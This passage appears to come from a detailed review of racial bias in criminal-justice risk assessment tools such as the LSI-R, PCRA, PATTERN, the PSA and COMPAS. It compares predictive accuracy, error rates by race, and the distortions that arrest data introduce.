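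The selective labels problem is smaller for people leaving prison, since most prisoners are eventually released, whatever their score. Studies of probationers still exclude people whom judges sent to prison instead. Many of these instruments also rely on an interview, so a racial gap in scores can come from differences in people's lives, the questions or the officer's scoring of the answers.

### The LSI-R by race

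Researchers have tested the LSI-R many times but have seldom compared its accuracy by race. Desmarais, Johnson and Singh reviewed 53 American studies of 19 instruments used after conviction, 27 of which concerned the Level of Service scales. According to Skeem and Lowenkamp, only three of the 53 studies allowed a comparison by race. In the LSI-R comparisons, each extra point raised the odds of reoffending by about 3% for Black people and 4% for White people. Skeem and Lowenkamp call these figures highly similar, but the difference compounds over the LSI-R's 54 points. A ten-point increase would raise the odds by roughly 34% for Black people and 48% for White people, though this comparison is rough because the per-point figures are rounded.

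The main meta-analysis found a larger difference. In 2014, Olver, Stockdale and Wormith combined 128 studies of the Level of Service scales, covering 137,931 people in several countries. Jimenez and colleagues report that the correlation between score and reoffending was 0.32 for non-minority people and 0.23 for ethnic minorities. If half of a sample reoffends, those correlations correspond to AUCs of about 0.68 and 0.63.

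Part of this gap may come from where the studies took place. The correlation was 0.43 in Canada, where Andrews developed the scales, and 0.22 in the United States. If a larger share of the minority samples came from the United States, their average correlation would be lower even if the scales worked equally well for every group within each country.

*The Validity of the Level of Service Inventory-Revised* avoids that problem because all 9,454 people in its sample were released from prison in one state, New Jersey. It reports that the LSI-R predicted reoffending within a year for every combination of race and gender. But the LSI-R was poor at separating people who reoffended from those who did not, and it was worst for Black men.

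Chenane, Brennan and colleagues (2015), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Predictive Validity*, tested the LSI-R on men in a Midwestern state's prisons. The LSI-R predicted which White, Black and Hispanic men would break prison rules, but it predicted how often they would do so better for White men. This is weaker evidence about crime after release, because prisoners live under constant supervision and staff decide which incidents to write up.

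There is less evidence on Native Americans. In 2006 researchers published a test of the LSI-R on 403 people under community supervision in a northern Midwestern state, of whom 140 were Native American. The LSI-R predicted new arrests best for White people and poorly for Native Americans, especially women. Only 40 of the Native Americans were women, so the result for them could easily change in a larger sample.

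One study of a mostly Hispanic group was more favourable. Flores, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *Validating the Level of Service Inventory—Revised on a Sample of Federal Probationers*, followed 2,107 people in a southwestern district and found an AUC of 0.69. With the score, age and sex held constant, being Hispanic did not significantly predict return to federal prison. This suggests that the same score meant about the same risk for Hispanic and other probationers on average, but the researchers did not test whether the relationship between score and outcome differed between the two groups. They also did not count returns to state prison, so a person who went there for a new crime was recorded as a success.

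Most of these studies therefore suggest weaker prediction for Black and Native American people than for White people. They provide little evidence about whether the LSI-R overstates or understates anyone's risk, because a correlation or an AUC doesn't measure that.

### Nebraska's probation records and its officers

Nebraska uses the LSI-R's successor, the LS/CMI, to decide which services people on probation should get and to inform judges before sentencing. Jimenez and colleagues examined 19,344 probationers over five and a half years and counted any later sentence to probation or jail as a failure. The correlation between total score and failure was 0.21, close to the American average in the meta-analysis. The odds of failure were 8.8 times as high in the top risk band as in the bottom one.

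The LS/CMI's correlation was almost the same for minorities (0.212) as for non-Hispanic White people (0.208). The researchers, who counted everyone except non-Hispanic White people as minorities, had expected the instrument to work less well for minorities. Minority probationers scored higher on average, at 19.0 against 17.5 out of about 42, and they scored higher in every area the instrument covers except alcohol and drug problems, one of the eight.

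Jimenez and colleagues also state that minority probationers did not return to probation at a higher rate, but their figures don't establish this. Their estimate comes from a regression that lets the effect of minority status differ by risk band, so it describes only people in the lowest band. It remains unknown whether a minority client with 25 points was more or less likely to fail than a White client with the same score.

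The team ran an experiment to test whether bias among officers had produced the higher scores. In 2015 the state called in its officers for a day of extra training, and 213 of them scored a nine-page transcript of a real interview with a 24-year-old man caught with drugs he intended to sell. Half read about a Black client called Tyrone Ferguson and half about a White client called Tanner Fitzgerald. The two versions differed only in the client's stated race and the names of the client, his relatives and his friends. The researchers randomly assigned officers to score the transcript before or after the training.

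Before training, the average score was 23.4 for the Black client and 24.7 for the White client. After training, the averages were 23.7 and 23.3. Neither the total score nor the score in any of the eight areas differed significantly by the client's race, although more than 90% of the officers were White.

This is good evidence against a large bias in scoring, but it can't rule out a small one. The published figures imply a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.8 points on the difference between the clients. The results are therefore compatible with officers adding up to about 1.3 points to a Black client's score, and the average gap in the probation records was only 1.6 points. The officers also knew they were taking part in training, and they read a transcript of someone else's interview. In ordinary work they choose the follow-up questions and judge a person's manner face to face, so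 bias has more ways to affect the score.

The experiment also showed that officers scored the same client inconsistently. Training cut the average score for education and employment from about 5.3 points to 3.3 and more than doubled the score for family problems, though the client's circumstances had not changed. Total scores varied widely between officers, and the standard deviation rose from about 4 points before training to 8 afterwards. Nebraska's high-risk band covers only scores of 20 to 29, so with that much variation the trained officers must have placed the same man in different risk bands.

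### The federal supervision instrument

Skeem and Lowenkamp's test of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) is the strongest evidence that an instrument used after conviction can predict about equally well for Black and White people. Lowenkamp helped develop the PCRA and worked for the agency that runs it. In the study's matched sample, the AUC for violent arrests was 0.72 for Black people and 0.75 for White people. Among those in the moderate risk category, 16% of Black people and 14% of White people had a new violent arrest.

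Skeem and Lowenkamp matched Black and White people to separate race from differences in age, sex and offence. But probation officers score everyone, and the Black people they score are younger on average and more often male. In the full sample of 48,475 people, the gap in average scores was 1.9 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.1 in the matched sample. White people also had 19% lower odds of any new arrest than Black people with the same score, and 26% lower odds of a violent one. In everyday use, then, the PCRA somewhat understated the risk of Black people relative to White people.

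Criminal history supplies half of the 18 points and is the main source of the gap in average scores. It accounted for 66% of the gap in the matched sample and 73% in the full sample. Work and education accounted for 28% of the gap in the matched sample, while drug problems, attitudes and social networks contributed almost nothing.

### PATTERN in federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 required the federal prison system to assess each prisoner's risk and reward people for taking part in programmes. The justice department built PATTERN for this purpose. It has separate scales for men and women, and for both any reoffending and violent reoffending. Its 15 items include age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed courses. Software now takes the information for reassessments from prison records, so an officer's impression plays a much smaller role than in the LSI-R.

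The risk label affects how soon someone leaves prison. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn five more. Over two years, those five extra days could add up to about four months. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog, notes that people at medium or high risk must also ask the warden before they can use their credits.

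The latest official review covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. PATTERN ranked them better than the PSA or LSI-R ranked people in most studies. On the general scale for men, the AUC was 0.80 for White men, 0.77 for Hispanic men, 0.75 for Black men and 0.73 for Native American men. But the same risk level corresponded to quite different outcomes:

| Risk level on the men's general scale | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
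|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

The table gives the share with a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years. Native American men labeled low risk had about the same rate as Black men labeled medium risk. Only 34 Native American men were labeled minimum risk, so their 12% figure is unreliable.

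The National Institute of Justice also compared men with the same score. A Black man's chance of reoffending was 6.6 percentage points lower than a White man's, and a Hispanic man's was 4.3 points lower, so the scale overstated their risk relative to White men. A Native American man's chance was 12.5 points higher. The pattern was similar for women: compared with White women, the chance was 7.9 points lower for Black women and 11.1 points higher for Native American women. Grouping all minorities together, as the Nebraska study did, would partly cancel out errors like these.

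Each additional point on the men's scale is associated with about 5% or 6% higher odds of reoffending. Converted roughly into points, a Black man with a score of 45 had about the same chance of reoffending as a White man with a score of 38 or 39. The low band ends at 39, so the Black man would not get the extra credit, while the White man could earn it if he was also at low risk on the violence scale.

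The violence scale instead understated Black men's risk relative to White men's. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than White men with the same score to have a new violent arrest. The PSA showed the same split between outcomes in Kentucky. The PCRA did not overstate Black people's risk of any new arrest, even though it also covers people from the federal courts. The direction of predictive bias seems to depend on the instrument and the outcome, so a finding about one instrument or outcome may not hold for others.

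Black men scored 13 points higher than White men on the general scale. Based on the review's counts of men in each category of each item, criminal history accounts for about 6.6 of those points, younger age for about 4.1 and education for only 0.2. Criminal history is the most heavily weighted item, but Native American men, who had the highest reoffending rate (72%, compared with 43% for White men), averaged about as many points on it as White men.

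The institute calls this kind of difference a form of racial bias and its "leading concern" about PATTERN. The tool overstated Black people's risk by more than it had in the previous year's review. Officials had already moved the cut-offs in 2022, which reduced the racial gap in risk levels but could not change what a given score meant. They are also trying to get data on convictions, in case relying on arrests is part of the problem.

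None of the people in the review had a PATTERN score while in prison, because the federal prison system began using it in January 2020. Consultants calculated their scores afterwards from old records. The next group, released in the year to September 2020, will be the first in which some people had earned credits based on their scores. The law requires a review every year, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* listed no later review of PATTERN's accuracy as of January 2026. The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted 141,209 federal prisoners with a PATTERN assessment at the end of 2024. Overall, 45% were rated medium or high risk, but the share was 59% among Black prisoners and 58% among Native American prisoners.

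### *Ewert v. Canada*

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent decades in federal prison in Canada, went to court to challenge five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to estimate psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual offences: the Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, the Static-99 and the Violence Risk Scale–Sex Offender. The LSI-R was not among them. Ewert argued that nobody had shown that the tools worked for Indigenous people. York University's *Ewert v Canada* (2018) explains that a high-risk label can lead to segregation and a smaller chance of parole, while low-risk prisoners have better access to rehabilitation and early release.

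A trial judge ruled for Ewert in 2015 and barred the service from using the tools on Indigenous prisoners until researchers had tested them. An appeal court reversed that decision the next year, holding that the judge had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In June 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada sided with Ewert by seven votes to two in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018).

The decision rested on a statute that requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The court held that this duty covers the results of risk tools and declared that the service had broken the law. According to a digest in Law Times, the court referred to a "long-standing, and credible, concern" that the tools perpetuated discrimination against Indigenous people. The court did not have to find that the scores were biased, because the service had failed in its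 duty by continuing to rely on the tools without finding out whether they were.

A declaration states what the law requires but does not order an agency to drop a particular tool. In practice, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018), the service had to check the tools for cultural bias or stop using them. The Canadian ruling was stricter than the warning about COMPAS that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had required in *Loomis*, because it made the agency responsible for the research, while a warning leaves the judge to guess how far to trust the score.

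Such research requires large samples. The American study of 140 Native Americans was too small to establish how well the LSI-R worked for them, and even the PATTERN review, which covered more than 40,000 people, included only 248 Native American women.

### Questions about work, housing and friends

The LSI-R, LS/CMI and PCRA add points for problems such as unemployment, and legal scholars disagree about whether a sentence should depend on them. As Skeem and Lowenkamp describe the debate, Sonja Starr accepts the use of criminal history at sentencing but objects to items about work, education, money and marriage. Leaving school early doesn't make a person more to blame for a burglary, and these items disadvantage poor people and minorities most. Bernard Harcourt objects to criminal history itself, which he regards as a proxy for race. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, argued in 2014 that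 sentences should not depend on characteristics a person can't change, and an instrument that met all three objections would have few items left.

Supporters of social items argue that they make the score less dependent on the criminal record. Whether this would narrow the racial gap in scores depends on which items receive more weight. On the PCRA, Black and White people differed as much on work and education as on criminal history, by about a third of a standard deviation. Criminal history contributed more to the total gap largely because it carried more points. Shifting points from criminal history to employment would therefore do little to narrow the gap, but shifting them to drug problems, attitudes or social networks would narrow it, because the two groups hardly differed in those areas.

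The case for employment items looks worse in Nebraska, where minority status explained 2.8% of the variation in education and employment scores but only 0.4% of the variation in criminal history scores. Both shares are small, but they suggest that the social items widened the racial gap there more than criminal history did. Scores on these items also changed the most after officers had a day of training.

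Removing the social items would make an instrument less predictive. With criminal history held constant, each point for a need on the PCRA raised the odds of a violent arrest by 18%. The instrument would also rely almost entirely on the criminal record.

Andrews also argued from the start that social items show officers what help a person needs. Among people whom the PCRA first rated high risk, the share who were unemployed fell from 79% to 49% by their second assessment. The item can therefore change, though many of these people had just left prison and might have found work without help. Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether changing most of these factors would reduce reoffending. It is also unclear whether lowering a person's PATTERN score does so. Men whose risk level fell during their sentence reoffended less often than men whose level stayed the same (36% against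 47%), but those who finished courses and avoided trouble may already have been less likely to reoffend.

The objection about poverty is much stronger when points for unemployment can add months or years to a prison sentence than when they lead to job training. Lowenkamp himself advises against using the PCRA for sentencing or release decisions without research on those uses, because its developers designed it for supervision. Nebraska uses the LS/CMI for both supervision and sentencing, so the same answer about a lost job can help an officer choose a service and also raise the risk level that the judge sees before sentencing.

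## False positives and false negatives by race, instrument by instrument

Most validation studies report AUCs and regression tests by race but not false positive or false negative rates. Henderson, Sevil and colleagues note in *Determining Racial Equity in Pretrial Risk Assessment* that such errors often go unexamined. COMPAS's false positive rates in Broward County were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. To compare another instrument with COMPAS, readers usually have to calculate its rates from published tables. The PSA study in Kentucky has enough detail for this, and the California Policy Lab published error rates for San Francisco. In both places, Black and White people had nearly the same rate of new arrests, but among those with no new arrest, Black people were more likely to have a high new criminal activity (NCA) score.

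### Working out the rates for Kentucky

The Kentucky study gives the number and percentage of Black and White defendants with a new arrest at each NCA score. Dividing the number by the percentage gives the total number of defendants of that race with that score. For example, 1,033 Black defendants with a score of 4, or 14.8%, had a new arrest, so about 6,980 Black defendants had that score (1,033/0.148).

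| NCA score | Black, new arrest | Black, all (approx.) | White, new arrest | White, all (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 (3.4%) | 2,000 | 746 (4.0%) | 18,650 |
| 2 | 421 (5.8%) | 7,260 | 3,098 (7.1%) | 43,630 |
| 3 | 620 (8.9%) | 6,970 | 3,843 (11.4%) | 33,710 |
| 4 | 1,033 (14.8%) | 6,980 | 3,708 (15.2%) | 24,390 |
| 5 | 558 (18.7%) | 2,980 | 1,946 (20.0%) | 9,730 |
| 6 | 384 (25.7%) | 1,490 | 935 (26.5%) | 3,530 |

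With the cut-off at 4, about 11,450 Black defendants count as higher risk. Of these, 1,975 had a new arrest and about 9,475 did not. In total, 24,572 Black defendants had no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 9,475/24,572, or 38.6%. The same calculation for White defendants gives about 31,060/119,241, or 26.0%.

The false negative rate is simpler to calculate because it needs only the arrest counts. Of the 3,084 Black defendants with a new arrest, 1,109 (36.0%) had scored 1 to 3. Of the 14,276 White defendants with a new arrest, 7,687 (53.8%) had scored in that range. The second line below shows the same calculation with the cut-off at 5.

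| Cut-off | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, White | Gap | Ratio | False negative rate, Black | False negative rate, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.6% | 26.0% | 13 points | 1.5 | 36.0% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 8.7% | 6 points | 1.7 | 69.5% | 79.8% |

As with COMPAS, raising the cut-off narrows the gap in percentage points but widens the ratio. Unlike in Broward, the base rates were similar in Kentucky, where 11.2% of Black defendants and 10.7% of White defendants had a new arrest. If the groups differed only in their base rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be 1.05 times the White rate, not 1.5 times.

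Equal error rates were possible here under Chouldechova's theorem, because positive predictive value at a cut-off of 4 was also nearly equal, at 17.2% for Black defendants and 17.5% for White defendants. The error rates differed because 41% of Black defendants scored 4 or more, compared with 28% of White defendants. If the false positive rate for Black defendants had matched the White rate, about 3,100 fewer Black defendants with no new arrest would have scored 4 or more.

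The scores also exaggerated the difference in risk between Black and White defendants. If defendants of each race had been arrested at the rate for all Kentucky defendants with the same scores, 12.2% of Black defendants and 10.4% of White defendants would have had a new arrest, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. The actual difference was about half a point. The regression for the NCA scale showed the same overstatement of Black defendants' risk.

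Geography may explain part of the difference. The Kentucky figures pool the whole state, and if Black defendants live mainly in counties that close cases quickly or make fewer arrests, they would have fewer new arrests at the same score for reasons unrelated to the instrument.

In *Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (2021), DeMichele and Baumgartner compared five error measures by race on the same Kentucky cases. They argue that the dispute over pretrial instruments persists because researchers have no agreed standard for predictive bias. Base rates for new arrests in Kentucky were almost the same across racial groups, so the objection by DeMichele and colleagues that error rates mislead when base rates differ mostly doesn't apply to that outcome.

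Differences in base rates explain more of the racial gap in false positives on the PSA's other two scales. At a cut-off of 4 on the failure-to-appear (FTA) scale, the false positive rates in Kentucky were 37% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants. Black defendants missed court more often (17% against 14%), which accounts for most of the ratio between the two false positive rates. The violence flag wrongly marked about 9% of Black defendants and 6% of White defendants. Black defendants had a new violent arrest almost twice as often, so the base rates alone would have produced a wider gap.

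### San Francisco's published rates

The California Policy Lab followed 9,881 people whom San Francisco released before trial, and counted scores of 4 or more for failure to appear (FTA) and new criminal activity (NCA) as high risk. Its text at one point wrongly describes the false positive rate as the chance that a high scorer does not have the predicted outcome, but its figures use the standard definition. The table gives the rates for Black, Latinx and White people.

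| Scale | Base rate (Black / Latinx / White) | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA, 4 or more | 47% / 48% / 54% | 23% / 13% / 22% | 64% / 72% / 59% |
| NCA, 4 or more | 57% / 55% / 55% | 46% / 24% / 33% | 40% / 59% / 48% |
| Violence flag | 23% / 15% / 15% | 14% / 4% / 8% | 74% / 85% / 76% |

The NCA scale produced the same result in San Francisco as in Kentucky. Because San Francisco is a single city, differences between counties cannot be the cause. Black people with no new arrest were 1.4 times as likely as White people with no new arrest to have a high score. They were 1.9 times as likely as their Latinx counterparts, although the base rates for Black and Latinx people were only two percentage points apart. The ratio between Black and White defendants in Broward was also 1.9.

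The California Policy Lab nevertheless found the NCA scale calibrated by race, since Black and White people with the same score did not differ significantly in their arrest rates. Both findings can be true because the scale separates people poorly. Among Black people in San Francisco, 55% of those with a score of 3 had a new arrest, compared with 60% of those with a score of 4. Crossing the line from "lower" to "higher" risk therefore reflects only a small increase in the arrest rate. If one group's scores cluster just above that line and another's just below it, the groups get very different labels even though their risk differs little.

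San Francisco's FTA scale has nearly equal false positive rates for Black and White people, even though White people missed court more often. If the scale's predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black people would have been about three-quarters of the White rate. At a score of 4, 51% of Black people missed court, compared with 68% of White people, so the same score overstated Black people's risk relative to White people's. Northpointe had argued that an unbiased score can produce unequal error rates, and this scale is an example of the reverse, a biased score with nearly equal false positive rates.

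For the violence flag, the higher base rate among Black people accounts for nearly all of the Black-White difference. The flag missed about three-quarters of the Black and White people who later had a new violent arrest.

Raising the NCA cut-off to 5 reduces the false positive rates to 16% for Black people, 6% for Latinx people and 12% for White people. The gap between Black and White people falls from 13 points to 4. But about three-quarters of the Black and White people with a new arrest then count as lower risk.

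### Places and instruments with partial figures

For Fulton County, DeMichele and colleagues report outcomes at each score for all races combined, so false positives can't be split by race directly. At NCA scores of 5 and 6, 784 of 1,679 people had a new arrest, and 50 of them were White. With the cut-off at 5, the false negative rate was therefore 92% for White people (597 of 647) and 83% for people of colour (3,565 of 4,299).

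The other 895 high scorers were false positives. For the two groups to have had the same false positive rate, about 148 of the 895 would have to have been White. Only a quarter of White high scorers would then have had a new arrest, compared with 47% of all high scorers. That is unlikely, because the regression in the same report predicted more arrests for White high scorers than for others. If White people had the county's average arrest rate at each high score, the false positive rates would be about 7% for people of colour and 2% for White people. These rates are estimates, but it is fairly safe to conclude that the rate was higher for people of colour.

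*Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, the report on Pierce County, also gives the number of people at each score only for the whole sample, so false positive and false negative rates cannot be calculated by race. Counts by race would have helped test whether the gap in these rates persists when base rates are equal, because 29.4% of people of colour and 29.3% of White people had a new arrest.

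Lowenkamp, DeMichele and Warren examined errors by race in *Replication and Extension of the Lucas County PSA Project*. According to APPR, false positives were more common among Black people than among non-Black people, and false negatives were more common among women than among men. Without the error rates, the cut-off and the base rates by race, the size of the racial gap cannot be compared with COMPAS's. Across all groups, 27% of released people missed court and 17% had a new arrest.

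Washington, D.C.'s pretrial tool has even less published detail. The Pretrial Services Agency's *Pretrial Risk Assessment in DC* (2022) reports that scores and misconduct rates vary by race, but that the relationship between them is stable across racial groups. If that is right, the group with higher scores probably has a higher false positive rate, for the reason Chouldechova gave. The same reasoning applies to the federal PCRA when it is used to predict any new arrest, because Black people scored higher on average and a given score meant roughly the same risk regardless of race.

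PATTERN's reoffending rates at each risk level measure how often a label was right. Calculating false positive and false negative rates from them also requires the number of men of each race at each level. Nebraska's LS/CMI results are correlations, which don't give error rates.

Evidence on the LSI-R is thin. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Whiteacre in connection with the view that minorities get more false positives and White people more false negatives. A study of people on probation found the opposite. *Psychometric Racial and Ethnic Predictive Inequities* (2015), which tested a common risk and needs instrument, found that errors fell more on "under-classified Blacks and over-classified Whites".

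Findings of over-classification can conflict even when the data agree, because they depend on the denominator. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that among defendants who did not reoffend, it gave a larger share of Black defendants a higher-risk score. But among defendants with a higher-risk score, a larger share of White defendants did not reoffend (41% against 37%). Among those with a low score, a larger share of Black defendants did reoffend (35% against 29%). A study that reports over-classification without its denominator can't be compared with ProPublica's result.

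Henderson and colleagues examined 351 defendants in an East Coast county that used a points scale called the Pre-Trial Release Risk Assessment, which shares the initials PTRA with the federal instrument but has its own items and scoring. Six of 69 Black defendants (8.7%) and 18 of 242 White defendants (7.4%) were false positives, meaning that they had a high score but completed supervision. Those percentages are not false positive rates, because the denominators include people who failed and people who were still under supervision (44% of the whole sample). With only six Black false positives, one more or fewer would also change the result noticeably.

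### How the PSA compares with COMPAS

The table lists the available rates in pairs, with the figure for Black people first and White people second, except that in Fulton County the first figure covers all people of colour. The last column gives the ratio of false positive rates expected from the base rates alone. For COMPAS, the error rates are ProPublica's and the base rates are Barenstein's corrected ones, which raise the expected ratio from 1.6 to about 1.8.

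| Instrument and place | Outcome and follow-up | Cut-off | Base rates | False positive rates | False negative rates | Ratio of false positive rates | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Broward | New arrest, two years | 5 of 10 | 43% / 30% | 45% / 23% | 28% / 48% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| PSA, Kentucky | New arrest, until case ends | 4 of 6 | 11% / 11% | 39% / 26% | 36% / 54% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
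| PSA, Kentucky | New arrest, until case ends | 5 of 6 | 11% / 11% | 14% / 9% | 69% / 80% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| PSA, San Francisco | New arrest, until case ends | 4 of 6 | 57% / 55% | 46% / 33% | 40% / 48% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| PSA, San Francisco | New arrest, until case ends | 5 of 6 | 57% / 55% | 16% / 12% | 74% / 76% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| PSA, Fulton County | New arrest, until case ends | 5 of 6 | 25% / 20% | about 7% / 2% (estimate) | 83% / 92% | about 3 (estimate) | 1.3 |
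| PSA, Kentucky | Missed court, until case ends | 4 of 6 | 17% / 14% | 37% / 28% | 44% / 48% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| PSA, San Francisco | Missed court, until case ends | 4 of 6 | 47% / 54% | 23% / 22% | 64% / 59% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| PSA, Kentucky | Violent arrest, until case ends | Flag | 1.8% / 1.0% | 9% / 6% | 81% / 83% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| PSA, San Francisco | Violent arrest, until case ends | Flag | 23% / 15% | 14% / 8% | 74% / 76% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
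| PSA, Lucas County | Not specified | Not given | Not given by race | Higher for Black people | Not given by race | – | – |

COMPAS has the widest racial gap in false positive rates, at 21 percentage points. The PSA's widest gap is 13 points, on the NCA scale in Kentucky and San Francisco. A county choosing between the instruments could easily conclude from these figures that the PSA is fairer.

The smaller racial gap in false positive rates in San Francisco is no evidence that the PSA is a better instrument than COMPAS. The cut-offs are unusually well matched, since COMPAS scores of 5 or more and NCA scores of 4 or more each covered about half of the Black and White people in their samples. But Black defendants in Broward had new arrests much more often than White defendants, while in San Francisco the two groups had nearly equal rates. If San Francisco's base rates had differed as much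 as Broward's, and the PSA's predictive value and false negative rates had stayed the same, its ratio of Black to White false positive rates would have been about 2.3, higher than COMPAS's. That figure is only a rough guide, because those other rates would probably have changed too.

The PSA's racial gap for new arrests persists after adjusting for base rates, at both cut-offs and in both places with usable counts. Most of the COMPAS gap disappears with the same adjustment, as do the gaps for the PSA's violence flag and for missed court dates in Kentucky. This doesn't make COMPAS the fairer instrument, because its unequal errors affected the same number of people whatever caused them, and the base rates themselves come from arrests.

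A false positive rate is also a poor guide to how often a high score is wrong. At a cut-off of 4, the rate for Black defendants was fairly similar in Kentucky (39%) and San Francisco (46%). But 83% of those above the cut-off in Kentucky had no new arrest, compared with 37% in San Francisco, because new arrests were much rarer in Kentucky.

The NCA gap comes from higher scores, not from more arrests, so one remedy is to change what the scale counts. APPR describes a 2023 study by DeMichele, Inkpen and colleagues that varied how far back the NCA scale counted convictions and sentences, from one year to ten. The PSA normally counts a person's whole adult record. Shorter periods reduced the share of Black people scored as high risk without making the predictions less valid. The study covered one large jurisdiction, but it suggests that counting old convictions may widen the gap without improving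 the predictions.

### What a fair comparison would need

The cleanest comparison of two instruments would score the same people on both and use matched cut-offs. Fass and colleagues came closer to this than most researchers. They tested the LSI-R and COMPAS on a cohort of 975 men released from New Jersey prisons and found that the instruments' predictive accuracy varied by race. But unless each man was scored on both instruments, the men scored on the LSI-R and those scored on COMPAS may have different base rates, as the people in Broward and San Francisco do.

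A pretrial version would take little work for the PSA, because researchers can score it from old records. Where a county has already given defendants the COMPAS questionnaire, researchers could add PSA scores to the same cases. They should also publish how many people of each race received each score, split by whether the outcome occurred. For two groups and six scores, that is only 24 numbers, and anyone could use them to calculate the error rates at any cut-off.

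Even those numbers would cover only people the courts released. In San Francisco, another 3,530 people stayed in jail until their cases ended. Nearly a third of them had a violence flag and 46% were Black, compared with 12% and 39% of those released. Some of the people detained would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble. If a judge detained them partly because of a high score, they were the most harmful false positives, but the table doesn't include them.

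## What rearrest data leave out

Validation studies count a person who commits a new offence but escapes arrest as a success. Pretrial studies leave out anyone who stays in jail until their case ends. Either gap can hide bias in an instrument or make a fair one look biased. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi criticise researchers for often paying too little attention to how the outcome data in validation studies are produced.

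### Calibrated to arrests, biased on offences

Suppose an instrument scores people in two groups from 1 to 3, and that police arrest half of the people in group A who commit a new offence but a third of those in group B.

| Score | New arrest, both groups | New offence, group A | New offence, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 90% |

Researchers see only the arrests, and on arrests the instrument is perfectly calibrated. But a member of group A with a score of 3 is no more likely to offend than a member of group B with a score of 2. If the cut-off is 3, only the group A member is classified as higher risk. Researchers could not detect this problem by collecting more arrest data.

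The evidence that police treat the same conduct differently by race is strongest for drug offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite a 2014 analysis by Rothwell. In surveys, White people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but the drug arrest rate was more than twice as high for Black people. Beckett and colleagues used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle. They found that police concentrated on certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, discuss the Seattle research and a study that used mobile phone movements to measure speeding. That study found that police issued tickets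 at different rates in neighbourhoods where drivers sped equally often.

Drug arrests matter because the PSA's new criminal activity (NCA) scale and the general COMPAS scale both predict new arrests for almost any crime. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026) notes that many studies of pretrial rearrest combine everything from serious felonies to petty misdemeanours. Such studies can't show whether a racial difference in rearrest rates among people with the same score comes from arrests for robbery or for drug possession.

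### Arrests for violence

Researchers who accept this criticism often use arrests for violent crimes instead. They argue that police have less discretion over whether to make these arrests, and that the racial mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys roughly matches the mix in arrest data. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this argument on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

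| Offence | Led to arrest, White offender | Led to arrest, Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Arrest data for assault and robbery are skewed in the opposite direction from those for drug offences, so a score calibrated to assault and robbery arrests would understate Black people's risk of committing these crimes.

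Most of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan. Fogliato and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why agencies with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and Black residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate.

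The incidents include only crimes known to the police, and some agencies may not have reported all of theirs. The researchers also used regressions to try to isolate the effect of the offender's race, but the size and even the direction of that effect depended on which kinds of incidents they included. The data therefore don't support a single correction factor for estimating offences from arrests.

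They do support using violent arrests to compare Black and White people within one city, where the differences in arrest rates were usually small. Statewide or national comparisons are less reliable. But violent arrests are the rarest outcome in most pretrial studies, and small counties have too few to test for bias.

### How much hidden offending it would take

Nobody knows how many of the defendants in Broward County reoffended without being arrested. In a 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues examined how many such cases would change the conclusions about COMPAS. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that police had arrested every Black defendant who reoffended, and added undetected reoffending among White defendants only.

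COMPAS passed a calibration test that used arrests to measure reoffending. It would fail that test if 20 White defendants with a score of 8, less than 1% of the White defendants, had reoffended undetected. This is a worst case, because COMPAS was already furthest from calibrated at that score. But if 7% of White defendants had reoffended undetected, COMPAS would fail a regression test whatever their scores were, and it would overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to White ones.

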